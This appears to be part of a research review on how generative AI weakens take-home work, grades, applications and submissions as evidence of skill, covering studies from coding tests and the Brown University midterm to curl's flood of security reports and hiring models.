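| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 24 | 86% |
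| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who had the assistant write everything worked in nearly the same way as those who generated code and then asked about it, but their quiz scores were 47 points apart. An employer who saw only the finished code would have had little basis for telling the two groups apart. However, the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more able or more curious. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what the developers would have learned over months of use.

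In a larger trial, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training in using it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks, but there was no evidence that they answered technical questions better without it afterwards. Their task scores would have been poor evidence that they had learned data science.

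### The patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, ran a longer study with people who already worked in the field. They gave two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI drafting tool for three months. The lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' materials after 10 and 90 days. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The tool raised the grades by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90.

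*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that junior lawyers' drafts (those by lawyers with less than seven years in practice) improved more with AI than seniors' drafts did. At 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed and marked up a patent without AI. Seniors who had been using the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, but juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the juniors' scores split, with more strong results and more weak ones. Interviewed for Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

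A law firm that judged its juniors by their drafts would therefore see them catching up with the seniors, even though the average gap in unaided judgment was widening. It would also miss the growing differences among the juniors.

The result for juniors is much less certain than the result for drafts. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full experiment (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Just 24 juniors did the unaided review, 17 who had been given access to the tool and 7 who had not. With groups this small, the standard error of a simple difference in averages is about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the gain among seniors. Juniors may therefore have gained as much as seniors did, or become worse at reviewing, without the experiment detecting it. Google built the tool, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors.

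### Practice records on Codeforces

Yao used a much larger sample: 10,419 programmers on the website Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Users practise on set problems and enter contests that give them a rating, much like a chess rating. Nobody supervises them, and although Codeforces banned AI in contests in September 2024, it does not enforce the ban. About a quarter of the programmers had also reached the finals of one of two international competitions, which take place in person, under supervision and without AI.

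Yao's model treats a person's unaided skill as *z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), where *e* is the effort spent practicing and *a* is the use of AI. AI makes effort more productive, but practice without effort builds no skill, so *L*(0, *a*) = 0. Two people can therefore submit equally good solutions while only one is learning. The difference appears when they have to work without AI, so supervised competitions should select mainly those who have been learning.

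Codeforces does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from a pattern in people's practice: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts overall and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among finalists, there was no reliable relationship. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one of the two competitions, the relationship was reversed for people who had begun competing after AI coding tools appeared. In this group, a shift towards the pattern that was one standard deviation larger was associated with their teams solving about 0.1 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

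Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which had removed people who let AI do their practice for them and left those who used it to learn. If that is right, the same practice history means different things depending on whether the person has also passed a supervised test.

But the evidence for this is fragile. The pattern did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to get the answer right first time. The pattern may partly reflect changing habits or growing experience. The difference between finalists and other users is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and Yao calculates that it could be close to zero if the people who stopped practising differed from those who continued. The contest result is based on 67 people from the newer group.

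People also seem able to learn without effortful practice. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. The AI group did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter that they could not edit, which suggests that the AI group had learned from good examples. Yao also cites a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant were still faster during outages than before they got it. AI-assisted work can make people more skilled, but an employer cannot tell from the work alone whether it has.

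### When unaided skill matters at work

Even a perfect measure of unaided skill would have limited use for an employer if that skill made no difference to people who always had AI. But relying on AI carries risks. Yao cites a study in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. In another, doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. This decline matters to a clinic whose AI system is sometimes unavailable.

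Expertise may not protect people from an AI tool's mistakes while they are using it. In another study that Yao describes, incorrect AI advice led both experienced radiologists and novice physicians to make more wrong diagnoses than they made with no advice. People who know enough to catch an error may still not look for it. As the tools become more reliable, the errors that remain may also be harder to see.

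None of these experiments measured how well either kind of test predicts performance in a job done with AI, so for now the choice between them has to depend on the job. When the employer can easily check the result, for example by timing a program, a test with AI allowed is a reasonable sample of the work, provided candidates' scores still differ. A law firm that relies on its lawyers to find the flaws in a draft has more reason to test that ability separately, and to make sure that the candidate, rather than the AI, is finding them.

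## Take-home exams and coursework

University teachers set essays, problem sets and take-home exams partly to help students learn and partly to find out what they have learned. Like an employer's take-home test, this work is good evidence of ability only if the student did it. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted unedited ChatGPT answers for undergraduate psychology assessments. According to Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024), the answers went undetected and scored about half a grade higher than those of real students.

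When students use AI for take-home work, their marks may stop measuring what they know, and they may also learn less. Either can happen without the other. A student who understands a topic but has ChatGPT write the essay gets an uninformative mark without necessarily losing any knowledge. Another who lets ChatGPT solve all the practice problems may learn little and fail a supervised exam, and that mark will be accurate. Supervision can therefore make marks informative again without improving what students learn.

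Students can cause either kind of damage without breaking a rule, just as job candidates broke no rule by using Claude on Anthropic's test. Ansari (2026) therefore argues in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* that the main problem is validity, not cheating. Only four of the 55 policy documents Ansari collected, mainly from universities, prohibit AI by default.

### The Brown University midterm

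The most widely discussed case did involve a ban. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, teaches an advanced undergraduate course that had never drawn more than 30 students, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. In spring 2026, after a campus shooting the previous December, he let students take the midterm at home for the first time, and 86 enrolled. They had eleven hours for an exam designed to take two, and he trusted them not to use books or other help.

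The average score was 96 out of 100, and about 40 students got everything right. Averages on earlier midterms, which Serrano considers easier, had ranged from 65 to 80. Many students also solved one problem by an odd, convoluted route instead of the direct proof, and ChatGPT took a similar route when Serrano and his assistants gave it the exam (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

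Serrano then announced that the final would be supervised. If the grades roughly matched the midterm's, both exams would count. If not, he would void the midterm and make the final worth 80% of the course grade. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 had perfect midterms. The 59 who remained had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final, in a course where the average had never been below 65.

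Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. Some of the press agreed, and *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) presented the result as the discovery of mass cheating. Sceptics answered that students do better with more time and less anxiety, that the final may have been harder, that the take-home format had attracted a different kind of student, and that a score near 100 can hardly change except by falling. Comparing the two averages can't show whether Serrano was right, because the supervision, time limit, stakes and possibly difficulty all changed at once.

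Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, looked instead at how each student's midterm and final scores were related, using anonymous data published by the news site Inside Higher Ed. The correlation was 0.06, so students who did better on the midterm were hardly more likely to do better on the final. The 23 students with perfect midterms scored from 0 to 86 on the final. One student improved by 4 points, and another fell by 100.

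### What the other explanations predict

To test whether the sceptics' explanations could produce such a pattern, Topaz and Bahl built a simple model of exam scores. Each score is the student's proficiency in the course plus or minus some luck on the day, cut off at 0 and 100. If proficiency has a standard deviation of *σ* across students and luck has a standard deviation of *τ*, the correlation between two exams before the cut-off is *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²). They assumed that *σ* was 12 points and *τ* was 7, which gives a correlation of 0.75.

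A harder final and class-wide anxiety each lower everyone's score by roughly the same number of points, so the students stay in the same order and the correlation hardly changes. The ceiling matters more, because a student who would have earned 102 and one who would have earned 115 both get 100. The loss of 27 students, many with top marks, also weakens the correlation. With all of these effects included, 2,000 simulated classes had an average correlation of 0.59. Nine in ten fell between 0.43 and 0.72, and none was as low as 0.06.

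The values of 12 and 7 are assumptions, and more luck would mean a lower correlation. Topaz and Bahl therefore tried many other values, each time adjusting the simulated classes to match the real one's two averages. Luck had to account for about 60% or more of the variation in scores before more than 1% of the simulated classes resembled the real one, and few teachers would knowingly use an exam that depended so much on luck.

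They also ran a permutation test, which doesn't require a model of proficiency or luck. To see how large a correlation chance alone could produce, they randomly reassigned the 59 final scores among the students 100,000 times and calculated the correlation with the 59 midterm scores each time. Of the resulting correlations, 95% lay between −0.25 and 0.26, and about 65% were at least as far from zero as the real one, so the real pairing looks no different from a random one.

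A test like this can miss a real but weak relationship. Topaz and Bahl checked for this by running the test on simulated classes with known correlations. It detected a correlation of about 0.41 in 93% of classes, but one of about 0.16 in only 23%. The result is good evidence against the correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 that the sceptics' explanations predict, but it does not rule out a weak one.

Students may not all have lost the same number of points, since some may have studied hard after the midterm while others gave up. To test this and other possibilities, Topaz and Bahl simulated 300 classes under each of several assumptions. They counted a simulated class as a match if its correlation was no higher than the real class's and its students' score changes were at least as spread out as the real ones.

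| Assumption | Average correlation | Matching classes (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's expected score falls by the same amount | 0.60 | 0 |
| Falls differ between students, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 0.34 | 2 |
| Proficiency on the two exams has a correlation of 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Proficiency on the two exams has a correlation of 0.25 | 0.16 | 30 |
| Proficiency on the two exams is unrelated | 0.01 | 124 |

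Even very uneven progress rarely produced the Brown pattern, which became common only when scores on the two exams were almost unrelated. That would happen if the midterm answers were not the students' own, but also if everyone worked honestly and the final tested quite different knowledge. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of these happened, or whether any cheating involved AI or ordinary copying. Some study partners did hand in nearly identical papers with the same mistakes.

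The case that students used AI therefore rests on other evidence, mainly the convoluted proofs. Serrano wrote both exams for the same course, and Topaz and Bahl know of no public account that describes the final as covering different material. AI use by a substantial number of students is the most plausible explanation, but the evidence does not support any particular number. One of Topaz and Bahl's models treats the class as a mix of related and unrelated pairs of scores, and gives the unrelated pairs a weight of 96.5%. The same weight averaged 85% in simulated classes where nobody cheated and the exams tested unrelated things, so it should not be read as the share of students who cheated.

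The scores also don't show who cheated. An honest student can do badly on the final, and a student who used AI on the midterm may know the material well enough to pass both. The 27 students who left have no final scores. Because the evidence is about the exam as a whole, it supports Serrano's remedy of voiding the midterm for everyone better than it supports punishing individuals.

### Unsupervised exams before ChatGPT

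The Brown correlation is also low compared with what researchers found before students had ChatGPT. Topaz and Bahl cite Diana Steger and colleagues' meta-analysis of 49 studies of ability tests. In the few studies that tested the same people with and without supervision, the two scores correlated at 0.58. Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn found a correlation of 0.59 for about 2,000 students in 18 courses at an American university that moved its exams online during the pandemic.

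If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means that about 70% of the students in the top half on the unsupervised exam would also be in the top half on a supervised one. At 0.06, the figure is 52%, when chance alone would give 50%. The older results also make luck a less plausible explanation for the Brown pattern, because the correlation could not have been 0.59 if scores on the two exams had depended mostly on luck.

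Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or not much help. Philip Newton objected that in their data, unsupervised scores were higher by 0.4 standard deviations overall and by 0.7 on multiple-choice questions. Unsupervised scores can be higher and still correlate with supervised ones, because a correlation depends on how students compare with one another, not on their average. If cheating added ten points to every score, the average would rise but the ranking would stay the same. An unsupervised exam could therefore inflate scores and still be useful for comparing students.

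Cheating was common by then. In surveys that Newton reviewed with a colleague, 30% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 55% during it. But a student who searched the web during an exam still had to understand the question, find something relevant and recognise the right answer, which better students could do more easily. With ChatGPT, a student can paste in the question and get a complete answer. If the correlation used to hold because better students were also better at searching, ChatGPT may have weakened it for the same reason that tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work.

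The comparison is limited because the Brown data come from one class, and Serrano's exams were a different kind of test from those in the older studies. Nobody has yet repeated Chan and Ahn's study on a similar scale with students who have current AI models, so the typical correlation today is unknown.

### Other courses since ChatGPT

A compulsory course in organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway offers a larger comparison, though without paired scores. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home with any resources they liked, including AI. In 2025, the university moved the exam to a supervised room and banned all aids. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) compares the grades of all 1,066 students over the five years. The failure rate never exceeded about 6% with the take-home exam but rose to 18.4% in 2025. Students also got fewer Bs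 and Cs, while the share of As stayed about the same.

This is what one would expect if AI mostly helped weaker students to pass and the best students did not need it. The examiners had discussed the risk of marking the 2025 students down because their prose was less polished than in take-home answers, and tried to avoid it. But the 2025 students also had less time and no books or notes. More importantly, the failure rate was already low in 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist or had only just come out, so ChatGPT cannot explain the low rate in those years. The study shows that the two kinds of exam were not interchangeable, but it is weak evidence about how much of the difference AI caused.

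Small studies of homework provide even weaker evidence. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared homework with supervised finals in several mathematics classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework averages ranged from 91 to almost 100, and final exam averages from 49 to 79. The correlation between homework and exam scores ranged from −0.18 in one class to 0.55 in another. Wang and colleagues suggested, based on the negative correlation, that good homework had become a sign of poor understanding.

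But a typical class in that course had only 25 to 30 students. With 28 students, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.2. When nearly everyone gets close to full marks for homework, small accidents also determine who ranks higher, whether or not anyone used AI. Some finals were harder than others, and there are no figures from before ChatGPT. Homework averages were about as high in a class that handed in handwritten solutions as in one that worked online. Handwriting alone is therefore probably not much protection, since students can copy out an AI's answer by hand.

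Some universities are cutting back on take-home exams before better evidence is available. According to Topaz and Bahl, Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later.

### Grades across whole universities

If AI is producing undeserved marks on a large scale, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on unsupervised work. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the records of 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest. They used a language model to read tens of thousands of syllabuses and work out how much of each course's grade came from homework, papers, projects and open or take-home exams. They then compared how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses with more and less of this work.

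The pandemic makes the comparison difficult because it had already changed exams and grading in the years just before. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore did the calculation twice, assuming first that the pandemic's effects had disappeared by 2023 and then that they had fully persisted. They found no detectable rise in grades under the first assumption and a small rise under the second. In both cases, they can rule out an average effect larger than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

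Two other studies did find a rise in grades. Naomi Hausman and colleagues studied about 36,000 students at an Israeli university and estimated that AI raised grades in the more exposed courses by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. Students in the lower part of the class gained the most. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, quote an earlier version of the study, in which failure rates fell by a third. Igor Chirikov examined a large public university in Texas and estimated that grades rose by 0.12 points more, on a 4-point scale, in courses consisting entirely of writing and coding tasks than in courses with none. The share of As rose by about 13 percentage points.

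The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the estimates on a common scale and found that most of the differences between their results and those of the other two studies could be due to chance. They also point out that the Israeli result disappears when each course keeps the classification it had before ChatGPT. The average effect on grades therefore seems to be between zero and a small fraction of a letter grade.

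This is hard to reconcile with Brown, where the midterm average was at least 16 points above the usual range. But a course grade combines many pieces of work, often including a supervised exam, and teachers can mark more strictly when everyone's work improves. They can also change the assessments. In the Midwestern data, courses had been moving back towards supervised work since the pandemic. Potasznik and Haehn add that teachers sometimes fail students they catch using AI, even if the students know the material, which lowers the average.

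Average grades could also stay stable if grades no longer distinguished stronger students from weaker ones. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues checked whether students with better test scores before university still got better grades. They did, and the relationship had not detectably weakened in courses with more unsupervised work. This is the best evidence so far that course grades still contain information about ability. It is indirect, however, because earlier test scores measure how well prepared students were, not what they learned in the course. The syllabus collection also leaves out some of the largest programmes, including computer science and business, where AI may have had more effect.

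### Practice scores and learning

To find out whether using AI reduces learning, researchers have to test students afterwards without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4 and then took an exam on their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this trial, students who could use GPT-4 freely scored 48% higher than those without it during practice, but 17% lower on the exam.

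These are relative changes. If students without AI had averaged 50 on both, those with GPT-4 would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the AI group was well ahead, when it had learned less. A third group used a version of GPT-4 set up to give hints instead of answers and, as Ansari notes, avoided the loss on the exam. The harm depended on how the tool helped, which fits Lira and colleagues' finding that people can learn from AI-written examples. The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the trial cannot show what happens over a school year.

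Rismanchian and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in data from ALEKS, an online math-learning platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to read and adjust an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Among high-school students it fell by 31%, and among fifth-graders it did not detectably change.

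ALEKS also runs a test that universities use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others do not, so the results show both effects of AI. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly, that share would fall to 53% with supervision and rise to 74% without it. A university that relied on unsupervised tests would miss the decline in its new students' ability to solve word problems and see an improvement instead.

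The rise in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students used AI during the test. The evidence that AI caused the supervised scores to fall is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the decline in the odds of a correct answer could be from 2% to 44%. The data on study time come from different students, and ALEKS does not record who used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation predicts opposite changes in the two kinds of test, but the changes could have different causes. If students' reading got worse after the pandemic, for instance, they would have found word problems harder in supervised tests, while AI could have hidden this in unsupervised ones. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

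Students who use AI for coursework do not necessarily learn less. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory programming course that permitted AI but required students to discuss their code in interviews. Average exam scores were within about 2.5 percentage points of those in two earlier semesters, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The course had also adopted a flipped classroom, in which students study the material beforehand and use class time for practice. The interviews or the flipped classroom may have offset a loss of learning from AI use, or AI use may have caused little loss.

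## More submissions than reviewers can check, and the shift to track records

A teacher has a fixed number of essays to mark, but almost anyone can send work to employers, scientific journals and open-source software projects. When AI makes submissions easier to produce, more of them arrive, and each still takes about as long to read carefully. Evaluators used to save time by glancing at the writing and reading only the promising submissions closely, but this works less well once weak submissions are also well written.

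Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of submissions that an organisation can check. If software can check a share *m* and people have time for a fraction *f* of the rest, the checked share is *m* + (1 − *m*)*f*. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts, with *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5. Software checks 20 and people check 40, so the share is 60%. If submissions double, software checks 40 but people still check 40, and the share falls to 40%. If software could check everything, the extra volume would not lower the share.

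Which manuscripts reviewers choose to check also matters. Suppose that a fifth of the manuscripts are good, and that reviewers have time for 40 and start with the polished ones. While polish is informative, 80% of good manuscripts and 20% of weak ones are polished. Once it is uninformative, starting with the polished manuscripts is no better than choosing at random.

| Manuscripts | Good ones found if polish is informative | Good ones found if it is not |
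|---|---|---|
| 100 (20 good) | about 16 | 8 |
| 200 (40 good) | 20 | 8 |

Higher volume alone slightly helps reviewers who only need some good manuscripts, but it lowers a good author's chance of being noticed from about 80% to 50%. When polish also stops being informative, that chance falls to 20%. Higher volume therefore affects an employer filling one vacancy differently from a software project that has to find every serious flaw in its code.

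### Job applications

LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen by 45% in a year, according to a New York Times article that Cui and colleagues cite. Many people believe that generative AI was a major cause. *More Friction Won't Fix Recruiting's Real Problem* (Flanagan, 2026), a recruitment company's blog post, relays what Andrew Stockwell, then head of people at Vendr, told WIRED. Stockwell said he used to wait a few days for at most 100 applications per role, but now sometimes received more than a thousand, many of them fake or so similar that he couldn't tell the candidates apart. He said his best-paid recruiters spent their days reading them.

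This is one employer's experience, and the LinkedIn figure does not separate AI from other causes, such as a weaker job market. Slightly better evidence comes from the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin. Gan reports that Yu and colleagues (2026) found that, after ChatGPT's release, occupations more exposed to AI received more applications but fewer positive responses from employers. Employers may have been overwhelmed, but they may also have needed fewer people in those occupations.

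Some platforms limit how many applications each person can submit. Freelancer.com gives free members six bids a month, while the cheapest plan that included its AI writing tool allowed 100. Even so, the average job in Cui and colleagues' data drew 51 bids. A quota gives applicants a reason to choose jobs that suit them, even if writing a proposal takes no effort. But it also restricts careful applicants, and selling larger quotas favours people who can pay.

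### Scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three sites where researchers share work before peer review. They trained a detector on abstracts written before ChatGPT and on GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. They then measured how the number of papers researchers posted changed after their first paper with signs of AI writing, compared with similar researchers who had no such paper.

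Starting to use AI was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%. For researchers with names classified as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. This supports the idea that AI removes a language barrier. But researchers who write more papers also have more chances to be flagged as AI users, so some of the apparent effect may reflect a productive spell that would have happened anyway.

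Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether complex writing still indicated good research. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

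If AI had only made everyone's writing alike, that would explain why complexity stopped predicting higher quality, but not why it began to predict lower quality. One possible explanation is that researchers who leave AI text unedited produce the most complex prose and are also less careful with their research. An editor could not easily use this pattern, because whether complex writing is a good or bad sign depends on which group a paper belongs to, and the editor usually doesn't know that.

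The evidence has other weaknesses. The detector was run only on abstracts and missed people who edited AI text heavily, so the "AI-assisted" group probably overrepresents careless users. Papers posted in early 2024 had little time to be published by June, although the pattern remained after Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting. The data also predate today's much stronger models, which may help with research as well as writing.

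Gan found that each ICLR paper has received about four reviews since 2021, even as submissions have grown. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. The conference seems to have maintained the number of reviews per paper, perhaps by recruiting less experienced reviewers or asking existing ones to do more. That number is therefore a poor measure of how closely reviewers read the papers.

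### Security reports to curl

The open-source project curl maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. It used to pay people who reported security flaws, and during 2025 its maintainers received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. According to the software news site LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people who sent bad reports failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but did not end them. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

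In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that by spring, reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Around 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, and more of the rest than before described ordinary bugs. Almost every report involved AI. Abolishing the reward may have discouraged careless reporters, but maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools are probably the main reason for it.

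Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. Maintainers could dismiss the junk that used to make up most reports, but they have to understand and assess a correct report, and usually fix the problem it describes.

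In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, after the project had asked to join. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The service had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities as claimed. Every report was very long, even when the problem was simple.

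Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Only those rated high or critical stay private until they are fixed. The maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, because AI tools often find flaws that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use. Publishing flaws before they are fixed gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but Stenberg accepts this because the maintainers could not cope otherwise.

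None of these rules favours reporters with a good record. Stenberg argues that the project can't ignore a real vulnerability, no matter how someone found it, because its users would remain exposed. An employer who ignores an unknown applicant may lose a good worker but can usually hire another. Evaluators are therefore more likely to rely on track records when overlooking good work does them little harm.

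AI has also made some of the checking easier. Reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. Maintainers can run it to see whether the claim is true, however polished the description is.

### A company that doubled its output

Inside a company, the people who write new code are already employees. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer got merged into the company's code. By April 2026, the average developer was merging 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

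He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimate that using AI raised output by about half. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused. The typical change almost doubled in size, so developers did not seem to be meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

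The number of changes more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

People more than doubled their reviewing, even as the share of changes they reviewed fell. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed roughly 89 of the earlier changes and 211 of the later ones. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

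The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, though it should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code without making it much worse.

The share of changes later reversed does not prove that quality held up. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were looking. Reversals also come after the changes they undo, so the share can look low while output is growing quickly. Code that works today but is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, many new projects and a workforce it had already screened.

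### Why evaluators turn to track records

When evaluators can't check everything and polish no longer helps them choose, they can look at what a person has already done. An employer can read a reputation score quickly, and an applicant can't improve it much by using a chatbot when applying. A record of completed jobs also reflects the judgment of earlier clients who saw the results. A referral works similarly, because the person making it has usually seen the candidate work and may lose credibility if the candidate does badly.

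Employers on Freelancer.com gave reputation more weight once the AI tool arrived, and the site also ranks bids by reputation score by default. The average job draws 51 bids, so an employer who stops reading halfway down may never see a newcomer's proposal. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science, where editors may rely more on authors' reputations and universities. If so, researchers at less famous institutions could lose some of the advantage they gained from AI's help with writing in English.

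Track records don't help evaluators judge people who haven't had a chance to build one, and they partly reflect who got earlier opportunities. AI may also have helped produce the recent part of the record. An employer who switches to track records because letters have become uninformative may still be choosing on much less information than before.

### When should an employer still ask for a letter?

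*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) examines what the best hiring rule would be if applicants differed greatly in their skill at making themselves look good. Each applicant in the model has an observable quality *z*, which summarises credentials and work history, and a hidden quality *x*, which also matters for the job. The applicant can submit a report *r* about *x*, such as a cover letter or take-home assignment. A report no higher than *x* costs nothing, while a higher one costs *c*((*r* − *x*)/*θ*), where *θ* is the applicant's manipulation ability and *c* rises ever more steeply. Manipulation ability makes exaggeration easier but does not help with the job. The employer, who fills a fixed share of places, announces a hiring rule, and applicants decide what to report.

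Suppose the job is worth 1 to an applicant, *c*(*u*) = *u*², and the employer hires everyone whose report reaches *R*. An applicant will make the effort if ((*R* − *x*)/*θ*)² ≤ 1, or equivalently if *x* + *θ* ≥ *R*. The employer therefore selects people for a high *x* + *θ*, although it wants people with a high *x*.

If a new tool raises everyone's *θ* by the same amount, the employer can raise *R* by that amount and hire the same people. If the tool makes *θ* vary more from person to person, *x* + *θ* becomes a weaker guide to *x*. Suppose *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *θ* is unrelated to *x* and spread evenly over a range of width *s*. The correlation between *x* and *x* + *θ* is then 1/√(1 + *s*²), which is 0.71 when *s* is 1, 0.32 when *s* is 3 and 0.10 when *s* is 10.

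Qian and Yu prove that no other rule avoids this, even one that gives people different chances of a job for different reports. Consider two applicants with the same record, one of whom has hidden quality higher by *d* but manipulation ability lower by *g*. Under any rule, the better applicant's chance of being hired can exceed the other's by at most *c*(*d*/*g*), because otherwise the weaker applicant would submit the better one's report. With *d* = 0.5 and the same cost function, the maximum advantage is 25 percentage points when *g* is 1 but only 1 point when *g* is 5. The best rule therefore approaches hiring on observable quality alone as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate.

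#### The two-track rule

Reports can still be useful before that limit. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly, without a report, and letting some of those who would otherwise be rejected qualify through a very demanding one. The employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct hiring to make room for them.

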